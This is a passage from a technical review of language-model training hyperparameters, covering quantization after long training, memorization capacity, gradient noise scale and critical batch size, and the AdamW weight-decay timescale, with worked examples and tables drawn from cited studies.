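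At high enough ratios, more training made the rounded model worse. This happens when an extra token raises the quantization damage by more than it lowers the ordinary loss. The D/N at this turning point varies with model size. If g and h are equal, adding δ to the Chinchilla formula and minimizing over D gives a critical amount of data that grows as N^(g/(b+g)), which is slower than N. Larger models would reach the turning point at fewer tokens per parameter, because they have seen more data by then and gain less from each additional token.

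Later work has questioned whether the amount of data is the cause. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025) followed published models with up to 32 billion parameters through training runs of up to 15 trillion tokens. Quantization error rose mainly when the learning rate fell near the end of a run, largely regardless of how much data the model had seen. In the paper's own training runs, changing the learning rate and other settings reduced the error. D/N may therefore predict quantization error only among models with similar training recipes.

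Training in low precision, unlike lowering the precision afterward, changes the effective ratio. Kumar and colleagues found that it acts like a reduction in the number of parameters. *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining* (2026) adds a corresponding reduction in the amount of data when the gradients are also in low precision. If a format reduced the effective N to 80% and the effective D to 90% of their nominal values, a nominal ratio of 20 would become an effective ratio of 22.5. The paper's formula also has an error term that more data cannot remove, so adjusting D/N would not fully compensate for the loss of precision.

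### Fine-tuning after long training

Developers usually fine-tune a model after its main training, for instance on examples of instructions and good responses. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters. One had trained on 2.3 trillion tokens and the other on 3 trillion. After the same kind of instruction tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens scored over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks.

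They attribute this to models becoming more sensitive to changes in their weights as training continues. When they added random noise to the weights of smaller models, the loss rose more in models that had trained for longer. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, so it could do more damage to the existing abilities of models trained for longer. Kumar and colleagues give a similar explanation for quantization, with rounding in place of random noise.

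The OLMo comparison varies D at a single N, so it cannot distinguish an effect of D/N from an effect of D alone. Both versions were trained on more than 2,000 tokens per parameter, far above the median for models of 1 to 10 billion parameters. It remains unclear whether the problem starts at the same ratio in much larger models.

### Memorization and capacity

The ratio also limits how much of its training data a model can memorize. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured this limit in *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?* by training transformers on random sequences. Random data contain no patterns to learn, so any improvement in prediction must come from memorization. The amount of stored information levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

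They then trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on real text. As long as the text held less information than the model could store, the model mostly memorized it. Once the text exceeded this capacity, the model memorized less of each example and began to rely on general patterns.

The relevant ratio is bits of data per bit of capacity, which one can roughly convert to tokens per parameter. In the experiments of Limisiewicz and colleagues, models trained with 10^20 FLOPs encoded English at about 0.95 bits per byte, or 4.3 bits per token at 4.57 bytes per token. With a capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter, data and capacity are equal at 3.6/4.3, or about 0.8, tokens per parameter. At 20 tokens per parameter, the text holds about 24 times as much information as the model can store, and at 1,000, about 1,200 times as much.

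Models at ordinary training ratios therefore cannot memorize most of their data. Morris and colleagues also found that it becomes nearly impossible to tell from a model's loss whether an average passage was in its training set. But the limit applies to the total amount memorized, which can be divided unevenly among passages. A model can still memorize a passage word for word at any D/N if it appears hundreds of times, so the ratio is a poor guide to the risk for a particular document.

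## Gradient noise and the critical batch size

A model's size and its ratio of tokens to parameters determine the amount of training data, D, but not how that data is divided into steps. A run on 20 billion tokens takes 40,000 steps with batches of 500,000 tokens and 5,000 steps with batches of 4 million. The second run can keep eight times as many processors busy and finish much sooner. But beyond some batch size, a larger batch hardly improves each step, and most of the extra data is wasted. That point depends on how much the gradients vary between examples. The candidate quantity is therefore the batch size B divided by the gradient noise scale, which measures this variation.

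### How far a noisy gradient can lower the loss

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, derived the noise scale by asking how much a single SGD step can lower the loss. Let G be the gradient averaged over all the data. The gradients of single examples scatter around G with a covariance matrix Σ, and the average over a batch of B independent examples scatters around G with covariance Σ/B. To second order in the learning rate η, a step changes the loss on average by

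−η|G|² + ½η² × [GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/B],

where H is the Hessian and tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term is the gain from moving downhill. The other two are costs due to curvature. GᵀHG comes from the useful part of the step, and tr(HΣ)/B comes from its random part, which shrinks as the batch grows.

This expression is a parabola in η, and its minimum is at

best η = η_max/(1 + B_noise/B),

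where η_max = |G|²/(GᵀHG) is the best learning rate for a noiseless gradient and

B_noise = tr(HΣ)/(GᵀHG)

is the gradient noise scale. At the best learning rate, the expected decrease in loss is also 1/(1 + B_noise/B) of what a noiseless gradient would achieve. If B is much smaller than B_noise, doubling the batch almost doubles the progress per step. At B = B_noise, a step makes half of the maximum progress. At ten times B_noise it makes 91%, so a larger batch can add very little.

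The Hessian of a large network is expensive to compute. If the loss had the same curvature in every direction, H would be a multiple of the identity matrix and would cancel, leaving

B_simple = tr(Σ)/|G|².

The simple noise scale is the variance of single-example gradients, summed over all weights, divided by the squared length of the mean gradient. Most measurements use this form, although real networks badly violate its assumption that the loss curves equally in all directions.

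Suppose a model has two weights with curvatures of 20 and 1, a mean gradient of 1 in both directions, and gradient variances of 100 and 1,000. The simple form of the noise scale gives 1,100/2 = 550, while the exact form gives (20 × 100 + 1,000)/21, or about 143. Swapping the two variances leaves the simple form at 550 but raises the exact form to about 957. The simple form is too high when the noise is mainly in flat directions and too low when it is mainly in steep ones. McCandlish and colleagues found that the two forms usually differed only by a small constant factor. In one image classifier where they measured both, the exact form better predicted how large a batch was useful.

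### What the noise scale counts

Multiplying the loss by ten multiplies both tr(Σ) and |G|² by 100, so their ratio, the noise scale, stays the same. Changing the unit of all the weights together also leaves it unchanged, but rescaling one layer relative to another changes it, as it does sharpness. The noise scale still has a unit, the number of examples, because Σ describes how gradients vary between single examples. A noise scale of 1,000 sequences with 512 tokens each is also 512,000 tokens. The pure number is B/B_noise, with both counted in the same unit. For language models, McCandlish and colleagues count tokens, because the useful batch size depended mainly on the total number of tokens and not on how they were divided into sequences.

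A program that splits each batch among several processors can measure the noise scale during training with almost no overhead. For a batch of size B, the expected squared length of the gradient is |G|² + tr(Σ)/B, so measurements at two batch sizes are enough to estimate both |G|² and tr(Σ).

Suppose eight processors each compute a gradient on 64 examples, and the program averages these into a gradient for all 512. The squared lengths are 16.625 before averaging and 2.953 after it:

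|G|² + tr(Σ)/64 = 16.625

|G|² + tr(Σ)/512 = 2.953

Subtracting gives tr(Σ) × (1/64 − 1/512) = 13.672, so tr(Σ) is about 1,000. Then |G|² is about 1, and the noise scale is about 1,000 examples. Even in the batch of 512, about two-thirds of the gradient's squared length is noise. This batch size is about half the noise scale, so a step makes roughly a third of the maximum progress.

The estimate of |G|² is a small difference between large numbers, so small errors in those numbers can change it a lot. A 1% error in the value 2.953 changes the estimated noise scale by about 3.5%. With batches of 1 and 64 examples, a 1% error in the larger batch's squared gradient length would change the noise scale by about 14%. Single estimates of |G|² can also be negative, so researchers average the numerator and denominator of the noise scale separately over many steps before dividing.

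### Trading steps against data

The same formula predicts how batch size affects a whole run, if the noise scale stays constant. Let T_min be the number of steps needed with noiseless gradients. With batches of size B, reaching the same loss takes

T = T_min × (1 + B_noise/B) steps and D = T × B = T_min × (B + B_noise) examples.

The smallest possible amount of data is D_min = T_min × B_noise, which very small batches approach. Eliminating B gives a hyperbola:

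(T/T_min − 1) × (D/D_min − 1) = 1.

McCandlish and colleagues define the critical batch size as D_min/T_min. They estimate it by training to the same loss at many batch sizes and fitting the hyperbola, without measuring any gradients. The theory predicts that this value equals the noise scale, suitably averaged over the run. The table shows the trade-off for a critical batch size of 1,000.

| Batch size | Steps, relative to the minimum | Data, relative to the minimum |
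|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 200 | 6 | 1.2 |
| 500 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 2 |
| 5,000 | 1.2 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 1.1 | 11 |

At the critical batch size, a run needs twice the minimum data, so it uses its data with 50% efficiency. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, use a stricter threshold. They allow only 20% more data than at a small reference batch size B₀. On the hyperbola, this limit is at

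B* = (D_min/T_min)/5 + 1.2 × B₀.

If B₀ is very small, the critical batch size under the 20% definition is a fifth of its value under the 50% definition, so two papers could correctly report 200 and 1,000 for the same network.

The derivation describes a single step, and choosing the best learning rate for each step is a poor way to train. When McCandlish and colleagues tried this with nearly noiseless gradients, the loss fell quickly for a few steps and then almost stopped falling. The hyperbola still fitted most of their full training runs well. The errors from considering only one step apparently affect small and large batches in about the same proportion, so they largely cancel when training speeds are compared.

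### Noise temperature and the rules for changing the batch size

A developer who changes the batch size must also change the learning rate, by an amount that depends on how far the weights move while the network processes a given amount of data. With batch size B, SGD processes D examples in D/B steps. Each step moves the weights by ηG on average, plus a random movement with covariance η²Σ/B. Adam divides the gradient by its recent typical size. For batches well below the noise scale, that size comes mostly from noise, so it is proportional to 1/√B. The table shows the total movement of one weight, where g is its mean gradient and σ² is the variance of its gradient between examples.

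| Optimizer | Average movement | Variance of random movement | Quantity to hold fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | D × (η/B) × g | D × (η/B)² × σ² | η/B |
| Adam | D × (η/√B) × g/σ | D × (η/√B)² | η/√B |

If the batch size is multiplied by four, the learning rate should be multiplied by four with SGD and by two with Adam. The run then takes a quarter as many steps and follows nearly the same path. Simon and colleagues trace both rules to work that treats training as a continuous process with random forcing, and they describe η/B, the learning rate divided by the batch size, as the noise temperature of SGD. Raising this temperature makes the parameters fluctuate further from the bottom of a valley in the loss, as heating a gas makes its molecules move faster.

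Both rules fail near the noise scale. With a noise scale of 1,000, the formula for the best SGD learning rate gives an 83% increase when the batch size doubles from 100 to 200, but only a 5% increase when it doubles from 10,000 to 20,000. For Adam, McCandlish and colleagues found that the best learning rate grew as B raised to a power between 0.5 and 1, depending on the task, before levelling off. They suggest that Adam's running average of squared gradients is sometimes too slow to follow changes in the noise, which would move the exponent towards SGD's value of 1.

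Lowering the temperature also raises the noise scale. McCandlish and colleagues cut the temperature by a factor of 16 partway through training, by lowering η, raising B or both. The measured noise scale rose by a factor of 16, then returned to about its old value when they restored the settings. This happened in an image classifier trained with SGD and in a language model trained with Adam. At a lower temperature, the weights settle closer to the bottom of the loss valley, where the mean gradient is smaller but the gradients of individual examples still vary as much.

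The example of a single weight with loss ½Sw² makes the connection exact. Suppose each example's gradient has variance V. After many SGD steps with a small η × S, the weight fluctuates around zero with variance ηV/(2BS). Its gradient is Sw, so the mean squared gradient is ηSV/(2B) and the noise scale is 2B/(ηS). Therefore

B/B_noise = η × S/2.

In this equilibrium, the ratio of batch size to noise scale contains no information beyond the first candidate, the learning rate relative to curvature. A real network is still learning and never fully reaches it. But a noise scale measured in a run with a badly chosen learning rate mainly reflects that choice, so comparisons between networks require well-tuned runs.

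### Does the noise scale predict the critical batch size?

McCandlish and colleagues compared the two quantities on image classifiers, image generators, a language model and game-playing agents. The values below are averages over training, counted in images, tokens or game frames.

| Task | Critical batch size | Simple noise scale |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 200 | 900 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 900 | 2,000 |
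| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 15,000 | 30,000 |
| Autoencoder for house numbers | 40 | 2 |
| Billion Word (language model) | 100,000 | 150,000 |
| Dota 2, one against one | 3,000,000 | 300,000 |

The noise scale predicts the critical batch size across almost five orders of magnitude, with errors ranging from a factor of about 2 to a factor of about 20. That is impressive for a quantity that can be measured in a single run with little extra compute, but it is less useful for choosing between a batch of 1 million tokens and one of 4 million. The errors also follow a pattern, since the noise scale was too high for classifiers and too low for the autoencoder.

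The noise scale grew during training because the mean gradient shrinks as the loss falls. For the language model, it rose from about 1,000 tokens to well over 100,000. Language models of three sizes had about the same noise scale at equal loss. Larger models eventually reached higher noise scales, but only because they reached lower losses.

Those language models were LSTMs, an older design than the transformer. In *OpenGNS*, Aach, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurements on modern networks and released the data. They trained 433 networks with 11 million to 1 billion parameters under muP, over a grid of batch sizes and learning rates. The networks include image classifiers, GPT-style language models and diffusion transformers, which learn to generate images by removing noise.

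The noise scale again depended strongly on the learning rate. Among language-model runs with the same batch size, it varied by nearly a factor of ten when the learning rate varied by a factor of 16. But among well-tuned runs on the same task, it followed nearly the same course even when the batch size differed by a factor of 16. In some cases, quadrupling the batch size and doubling the learning rate left the curve almost unchanged, as the rule for Adam predicts.

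Well-tuned networks of different width also had about the same noise scale at equal training loss. All the language models trained on 20 billion tokens, about 900 tokens per parameter for the smallest and 20 for the largest. They all had 12 layers, so their ratio of width to depth varied tenfold. The noise scales therefore agreed even though these two ratios, the candidates of the two previous sections, differed between models. The evidence here best supports similarity between networks at the same loss, rather than at the same point in their runs. A developer can measure the curve of noise scale against loss on a small model, but only down to that model's final loss, and has to extrapolate for the rest of a larger model's run.

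Even when the noise scale agrees across sizes, it can be an inaccurate estimate of the critical batch size. Aach and colleagues calculated the critical batch size with the 20% definition and found that the noise scale was too low for language and diffusion models and too high for the image classifiers. The errors were in the same direction at thresholds of 10%, 30% and 50%, although the gap for the classifiers nearly closed at 50%.

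The hyperbola changes how one should read these errors. If the theory were exactly right, the noise scale would equal the critical batch size under the 50%-efficiency definition and so be up to five times larger than the one under the 20% definition. Some overestimation is therefore expected, and the classifiers may not contradict the theory much. The language models contradict it more than the raw comparison suggests. For a noise scale of 1 million tokens and their smallest batch of 32,768, the formula for B* gives about 240,000 tokens, but the measured value was above 1 million, more than four times larger. (Aach and colleagues identify their 50% threshold with the original definition. If it allows 50% more data, as the 20% threshold allows 20% more, it is stricter than the original, which allows twice the data.)

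They suggest unequal curvature as a cause. A few tokens are very common in text and most are rare, which is known to produce very unequal curvature. The example with two weights shows that the simple noise scale is too low when the noise is concentrated in steep directions.

The choice of optimizer is another possible cause. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2019) found in *Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?* that Adam and K-FAC, an optimizer that uses an estimate of the curvature, have much larger critical batch sizes than SGD, so a single number calculated from raw gradients cannot equal the critical batch size for every optimizer. The original derivation assumes SGD steps, and *OpenGNS* contains the noise of raw gradients, before Adam rescales them. McCandlish and colleagues tried using gradients rescaled as in Adam and got mixed results.

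### Measuring the critical batch size by branching

One can also test larger batches directly instead of relying on the noise scale. Merrill, Arora and colleagues did this in *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025), using OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They trained several copies of a saved checkpoint for another 2 billion tokens, multiplying the batch size by a different factor k for each copy and the learning rate by √k. They took the critical batch size to be the largest one whose final loss was within 0.01 of the loss at every smaller size.

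In both models, the critical batch size was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly and then levelled off near 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens, or about 17 million tokens. The simple noise scale was several orders of magnitude lower and, for the larger model, did not follow the same trend. Merrill and colleagues conclude that the noise scale is not a reliable substitute for the critical batch size.

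This discrepancy is so large partly because branching uses a third definition of the critical batch size. It tests whether the loss recovers after the batch size changes, rather than how much data a larger batch wastes. Aach and colleagues regard the result as closer to the largest stable batch size, which should be higher. The tolerance of 0.01 supports their reading, because late in a long run, 2 billion more tokens lower the loss by far less than that. The refitted Chinchilla formula gives a decrease of about 0.0003 between 300 and 302 billion tokens. A branch that learned nothing new could therefore pass the test, as long as the larger batch and learning rate did no damage. OLMo used different data, so the decrease will differ, but it would have to be about 30 times larger to reach the tolerance.

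A full training run gives stronger evidence. Merrill and colleagues trained three models with 1 billion parameters on 608 billion tokens, then on another 50 billion while the learning rate fell to zero. For one model, they started with batches of 1,024 documents and doubled the batch size after 168 billion and 503 billion tokens, when the branching measurements indicated that doubling was safe.

| Batch size, in documents | Steps saved | Final training loss | Loss on answers to test questions, bits per byte |
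|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 throughout | 0% | 2.5486 | 0.9999 |
| 1,024, then 2,048, then 4,096 | 43% | 2.5433 | 1.0076 |
| 4,096 throughout | 75% | 2.5506 | 1.0193 |

Raising the batch size in stages saved 43% of the steps and gave a slightly lower training loss. The constant large batch saved far more steps, and its loss was only 0.002 higher than the small batch's. Each setting was run only once, so such small differences may be due to chance. The case for increasing the batch gradually is therefore weaker than the case for using large batches at all. The loss on correct answers to test questions rose with the batch size, although training loss hardly changed. Merrill and colleagues tested the staged schedule only on the smaller model.

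McCandlish and colleagues calculated that the batch size should grow during training as the square root of the noise scale. In their image classifier, where the noise scale grew slowly, the predicted efficiency gain from this schedule was only about 4%, though the measured gains sometimes looked larger. The gain should be greater in runs where the noise scale changes more.

### Growth with data and model size

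With a rule based on model size and the amount of training data, a developer could calculate the right batch size before training. But larger language models are usually trained on more tokens, so it is hard to tell whether model size or the amount of data makes larger batches useful.

Zhang and colleagues separated them in experiments on transformers with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters. At each batch size, they counted the steps needed to reach a target loss. They kept the learning rate constant and evaluated a running average of the weights, so they did not have to choose the run length in advance. This avoids the mismatched learning-rate schedules that affected early work on compute-optimal training.

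When N and D grew together at a fixed ratio, the critical batch size under the 20% definition grew as N^0.47, which is a 3.5-fold increase over the 14-fold range of model sizes. When N grew alone, with the data held at about 3 billion tokens, it grew as N^0.087, which is a 26% increase over the same range. Training a model of constant size for longer raised the critical batch size about as much as increasing N and D together. A network with four times the parameters had the same curve whether the extra parameters came from width or depth.

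*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) gives the resulting rule as

B* = 22.91 × D^0.47,

with both quantities in tokens, and applies it to runs of 1 to 152 billion tokens. The rule gives critical batch sizes of about 0.39 million and 4.1 million tokens at the two ends of this range. After subtracting a 20% safety margin and rounding down to a power of two, the batch sizes are about 0.26 million and 2.1 million. The candidate control variable is then B/D^0.47.

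Zhang and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for each half of the result. Under muP, at any given batch size, a network's loss curve approaches a limit as its width grows. The number of steps to a target loss then stops depending on the width, and so does the critical batch size. For the effect of data, they analysed linear regression trained by SGD in one pass over D examples. At fixed D, the error depends on the learning rate η and batch size B only through their ratio, η/B. A lower ratio averages out more noise but moves the weights less from their starting point. Longer runs can use a lower ratio, and since stability limits η, the largest batch that keeps the best rate of improvement grows with D.

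The exponent in this model depends on the data. Suppose the variance of the inputs along their i-th direction falls as i^−a, and that direction's contribution to the answer falls as i^−b. For b between a and 2a + 1, the critical batch size grows as D^(1 − a/b). With a = 1.5, this gives D^0.4 for b = 2.5 and D^0.5 for b = 3. If b is less than a, the critical batch size does not grow. The exponent might therefore differ from 0.47 for other kinds of text or for data other than text.

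The measurements on OLMo support the weak dependence on model size, because the 1-billion and 7-billion models had similar curves. Extrapolating the rule to 600 billion training tokens gives a critical batch size of about 8 million tokens, roughly half of OLMo's plateau, which is fairly close given the different definitions. The plateau is harder to reconcile with the rule, because if the critical batch size stops rising partway through a run, its average over longer runs should level off too, but D^0.47 keeps growing. Merrill and colleagues note that they cannot tell whether their measurements would reproduce the rule.

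Zhang and colleagues' results are also hard to reconcile with the finding that noise depends on loss. A larger model reaches a lower loss on the same amount of data, so if the critical batch size depended only on loss, it should rise with model size. They found almost no increase. However, Aach and colleagues report about the same critical batch size across model sizes at equal loss, which would be surprising if it depended only on the amount of data. The two accounts can approximately agree over a small range of model sizes, but not in general. Deciding between them would require comparing models of very different sizes, both at equal loss and at equal amounts of data, using a single definition of the critical batch size.

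### When wider networks need more noise

Park and colleagues found a clear case in which holding a noise measure fixed across widths is wrong. Despite its similar name, their measure is a temperature, not a number of examples. It is based on the noise scale of SGD, which *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) defines as approximately the learning rate times the training set size, divided by the batch size. Dividing this by the variance of the initial weights gives the normalized noise scale from the first section.

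They trained simple feedforward, convolutional and residual networks of different widths to classify small images, with 20 random initializations for each setting. For each width, they found the noise level that gave the best test accuracy, once by varying the batch size and once by varying the learning rate, with consistent results. Without batch normalization (a layer that rescales activations using statistics of the current batch), the best normalized noise scale was proportional to the width.

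How the best η/B changes with width depends on the network's parameterization. In the standard scheme, the initial variance falls as one over the width, so proportional growth of the normalized noise leaves the best η/B unchanged. In the neural tangent parameterization, the initial variance does not depend on the width, so the best η/B grows in proportion to the width. In either case, the limit on stable learning rates eventually forces wider networks to use smaller batches. Since a batch must contain at least one example, Park and colleagues suggest that very wide networks might be unable to reach their best noise level.

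Narrow and wide networks had very similar test accuracy at the same normalized noise, provided the noise was below the best level. Wide networks did better mainly because they tolerated more noise before their accuracy fell. Matching the noise across widths would therefore have hidden most of the benefit of width.

Large language models are trained under different conditions from Park and colleagues' networks, which were trained on the same images many times, at least 120 times for handwritten digits and 240 for pictures of clothing. A network trained this way can fit its training images and still do badly on new ones. Noise seems to counteract this, though nobody knows exactly why. When a language model is trained on nearly every token only once, its training loss already measures performance on new text, so noise has little overfitting to prevent. Park and colleagues also judged each setting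 by test accuracy after very long training, whereas the critical batch size concerns how quickly a run reaches a given loss. They used SGD with momentum, a constant learning rate and no weight decay. In one-pass training, the training set size is D, so the original noise scale becomes η × D/B, which is the inverse of the AdamW timescale without the factor λ.

Developers who run short of text repeat it, as the previous section described, and after enough passes their models might also benefit from noise. The best batch size could then depend on width in a way that one-pass experiments cannot reveal. Park and colleagues did not use muP either. The muP language models in *OpenGNS* trained in a single pass, and their well-tuned runs had about the same gradient noise scale at equal loss over a tenfold range of widths. That noise scale varies inversely with temperature, so if the best temperature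 changed strongly with width, those runs should have shown it.

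## Weight decay, learning rate and length of training

The last main candidate is the AdamW timescale τ, the fraction of a training run over which the weights average past updates. It combines four settings that a developer chooses before training: the learning rate η, the weight decay λ, the batch size B and the amount of data D.

### AdamW as a moving average

At every step, AdamW changes each weight by the rule

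new weight = (1 − ηλ) × old weight − η × u,

where u is Adam's normalized gradient, m/(√s + ε). Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset*, pointed out that this is an exponential moving average, which takes in new values by the rule

new average = (1 − α) × old average + α × new value.

The two equations match if α = ηλ and the new value is −u/λ. Each weight is therefore an average of past updates, in which an update from k steps ago has a share of about ηλ × e^(−kηλ). This share shrinks at the same rate as a weight that receives no gradient, so the decay time from the first section is also the time over which the weights average past updates. As a fraction of the run, it is

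τ = 1/(η × λ × T) = B/(η × λ × D).

The units in τ cancel, as the first section showed. Unlike tokens per parameter, τ does not depend on the tokenizer, because B and D are both measured in tokens.

With a constant learning rate, a fraction e^(−1/τ) of the initial weights remains at the end of the run, which is 0.7% for τ = 0.2 and 37% for τ = 1. The learning rate falls during most runs, so researchers calculate τ from its peak value. Ignoring warmup, if the learning rate falls linearly to zero, an update made with a fraction f of the run remaining contributes to the final weights in proportion to f × e^(−f²/(2τ)). This contribution is largest at f = √τ, which is about three-quarters of the way through the run for τ = 0.07. Two runs with the same τ average their data in the same way only if their learning-rate schedules have the same shape.

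### The timescale in Llama 2

τ can vary within one model family, as in Meta's Llama 2. According to *Llama 2* (2023), all four models trained on 2 trillion tokens in batches of 4 million, so each took 500,000 steps. All used λ = 0.1, but the two larger models had half the learning rate of the two smaller ones. For the smallest model, η × λ × T = 0.0003 × 0.1 × 500,000 = 15, so τ = 1/15.

| Model | Learning rate η | τ | Tokens per parameter |
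|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.0003 | 0.067 | 286 |
| 13B | 0.0003 | 0.067 | 154 |
| 34B | 0.00015 | 0.133 | 59 |
| 70B | 0.00015 | 0.133 | 29 |

The largest model averaged its updates over twice as large a fraction of its run as the smallest did. The models in the family differed in both τ and tokens per parameter.

### An exact result for one kind of network

In one case, Wang and Aitchison could prove that η and λ matter mainly through their product. They considered scale-invariant networks, whose outputs stay the same when someone multiplies all the weights by a positive constant. Normalization layers give parts of a modern network this property. Two AdamW runs on such a network compute the same function at every step if they have the same η × λ throughout and the same η/σ at the start, where σ is the typical size of the initial weights. (Adam's small constant ε has to change in step.)

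For example, a run with η = 0.001, λ = 0.1 and σ = 0.02 is equivalent to one with η = 0.0005, λ = 0.2 and σ = 0.01. The second run is in effect the first with its weights expressed in a unit twice as large. The theorem is an example of dimensional analysis, since the three quantities η, λ and σ involve one unit and so form two independent dimensionless groups.

Wang and Aitchison expect η/σ to matter less as the influence of the initial weights fades, which leaves η × λ as the main quantity. But the theorem only compares runs of the same network for the same number of steps, so it gives no reason to expect the best τ to carry over to a longer run or a larger network. They hypothesized that it would and tested this by experiment.

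### Noise and the starting point

The choice of τ involves a compromise, which Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, describe with a noisy quadratic model. Take a single weight w with loss ½Sw², where S is the curvature, and suppose AdamW averages values scattered at random around the minimum at w = 0. With a constant learning rate, the expected loss after a fraction f of the run is

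(S × v/(4τ)) × (1 − e^(−2f/τ)) + ½S × w₀² × e^(−2f/τ).

Here w₀ is the initial weight, and v is the variance that would remain after averaging the noise over the whole run. The first term comes from noise and levels off at S × v/(4τ), which is higher when τ is small because the average then covers fewer updates. The second term is the effect of the starting point and decays faster when τ is small. The table uses S = 2, w₀ = 1 and v = 0.01.

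| τ | Loss after 10% of the run | Loss at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.116 | 0.100 |
| 0.5 | 0.674 | 0.028 |
| 5 | 0.961 | 0.671 |

With τ = 0.05, the loss falls quickly and then levels off at the noise floor. With τ = 5, the weight barely changes from its initial value. With the intermediate value, the loss falls slowly at first but ends lowest.

Lowering the learning rate during the run lengthens the timescale, which at any moment is 1/(η × λ × T) with the current η. The average then takes in more updates, and the noise shrinks. A run with a small τ can therefore reduce its noise late in training, which produces a steep final drop in the loss.

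The model treats the averaged values as given in advance, but in real training each update depends on the current weights, and therefore on earlier updates. The moving average is still an exact way to write AdamW's update rule, but the predictions about loss need experimental support.

### Three ways to change the timescale

In *Scaling with Collapse*, Bergsma and colleagues tested whether τ determines the shape of the loss curve. They trained GPT-2-style models with 610 million parameters on 80 tokens per parameter, decreasing the learning rate linearly to zero. They varied the learning rate in one set of runs, the weight decay in another, and the batch size in a third. They divided each loss curve by its final value and plotted it against the fraction of training completed.

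Runs with the same τ had very similar loss curves, regardless of which of the three settings was changed to reach it. With a larger τ, the loss fell more early in training and less late, as expected from the argument about falling learning rates. With a constant learning rate, the final drop disappeared, and the curves for smaller τ were lower throughout.

This result helps in choosing a batch size. Developers usually keep λ constant when they compare batch sizes, which changes τ. In such a comparison, the normalized curves crossed, so the loss partway through did not reliably predict the final result. When the team adjusted λ to keep τ constant, the curves stayed in the same order, and the best batch size was clear after about a quarter of the run.

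Even at constant τ, training on more tokens per parameter changed the shape of the normalized curves, making them fall earlier and then flatten. The experiment used a single model size; the next section covers what happens across sizes.

### Is the best timescale constant?

Wang and Aitchison found that the best τ hardly changes with the amount of data. They trained two image classifiers, a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, on subsets of ImageNet with 80,000 to 1.28 million small images. Every run used the same batch size and learning rate and made 100 passes over the data. The best λ fell sharply as the data grew, while the best timescale, measured in passes over the data, was fairly stable. Because the number of passes was fixed, the best τ was fairly stable too.

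They got a similar result for width. muP lowers η in wider networks, so a constant λ makes τ grow with width. In ResNets and small GPT models trained with muP, the best λ shifted with width, but the best base λ was much more stable when they scaled λ in proportion to width. They attribute the poor transfer of learning rates under muP with constant λ to this change in τ, whereas Kosson and colleagues explain it by the loss of alignment between updates and inputs. Both explanations support raising λ in proportion to width.

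For language models, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, found that the best τ depends strongly on the number of tokens per parameter. They trained about 400 models with 111 million to 3.3 billion parameters on 20 to 1,280 tokens per parameter. For most combinations of model size, data and batch size, they tried values of λ that differed by factors of two, then fitted a parabola to find the best τ. The results followed

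best τ = 1.084 × (D/N)^(−0.527).

| Tokens per parameter | Best τ |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.22 |
| 80 | 0.11 |
| 320 | 0.052 |
| 1,280 | 0.025 |

The fit is close (R² = 0.975). It also predicted the best τ for larger runs left out of the fit, including one with about 1,000 times the compute of the smallest run. Within this range, the best value of one dimensionless quantity is a function of another, much as the friction coefficient of a pipe is a function of the Reynolds number.

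The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Wang and Aitchison trained on the same images 100 times, while *Power Lines* trained language models on a single pass over the data. The most direct comparison comes from a GPT model with 124 million parameters, which Wang and Aitchison trained for about four passes over a quarter, a half and all of a text collection. They report a stable τ, whereas the power law predicts that a fourfold increase in data should halve the best τ. But they tried values of λ a factor of two apart, with one random seed, so the predicted change is only about one step of their grid. Their image experiments are harder to reconcile with the law, which predicts a fourfold drop in the best τ over the 16-fold range of data they tested.

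The noisy quadratic model suggests why the best τ might fall in longer runs. If each update is equally noisy, taking ten times as many steps reduces v to a tenth of its value, so the average can cover a smaller fraction of the run. With the numbers from the earlier example, the best τ falls from 0.33 to 0.24. The power law implies a much larger drop, by a factor of 3.4, so the model predicts the direction of the change but underestimates its size.

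For the four Llama 2 models, from smallest to largest, the power law gives a best τ of 0.055, 0.076, 0.13 and 0.19. The actual values are within 40% of these, although the law comes from different data and a different tokenizer. *Scaling with Collapse* calls τ mis-scaled in this family, and τ did differ between models, but by the power law it was not far from the best value for any of them.

### Changing the batch size

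If the best τ depends only on tokens per parameter, the best λ should grow in proportion to B when η, N and D are fixed. Bergsma and colleagues found that it does for a model with 610 million parameters and 20 tokens per parameter, at batch sizes from 63 to 2,016 sequences of 2,048 tokens each. The table gives their losses for some of these batch sizes and a larger one. The second column shows τ at the common default of λ = 0.1, calculated from their settings.

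| Batch size, in sequences | τ with λ = 0.1 | Loss, default settings | Loss, best η | Loss, best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63 | 0.05 | 2.595 | 2.583 | 2.579 |
| 252 | 0.21 | 2.563 | 2.563 | 2.563 |
| 1,008 | 0.84 | 2.599 | 2.597 | 2.592 |
| 2,016 | 1.7 | 2.649 | 2.625 | 2.637 |
| 8,064 | 6.7 | 2.923 | 2.923 | 2.891 |

The default λ was best at a batch size of 252 sequences, where it gives almost exactly the τ that the power law recommends. No single λ can be right for every batch size and run length. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) likewise reports that the λ that gives the lowest pretraining loss is 0.1 in some training regimes and higher in others.

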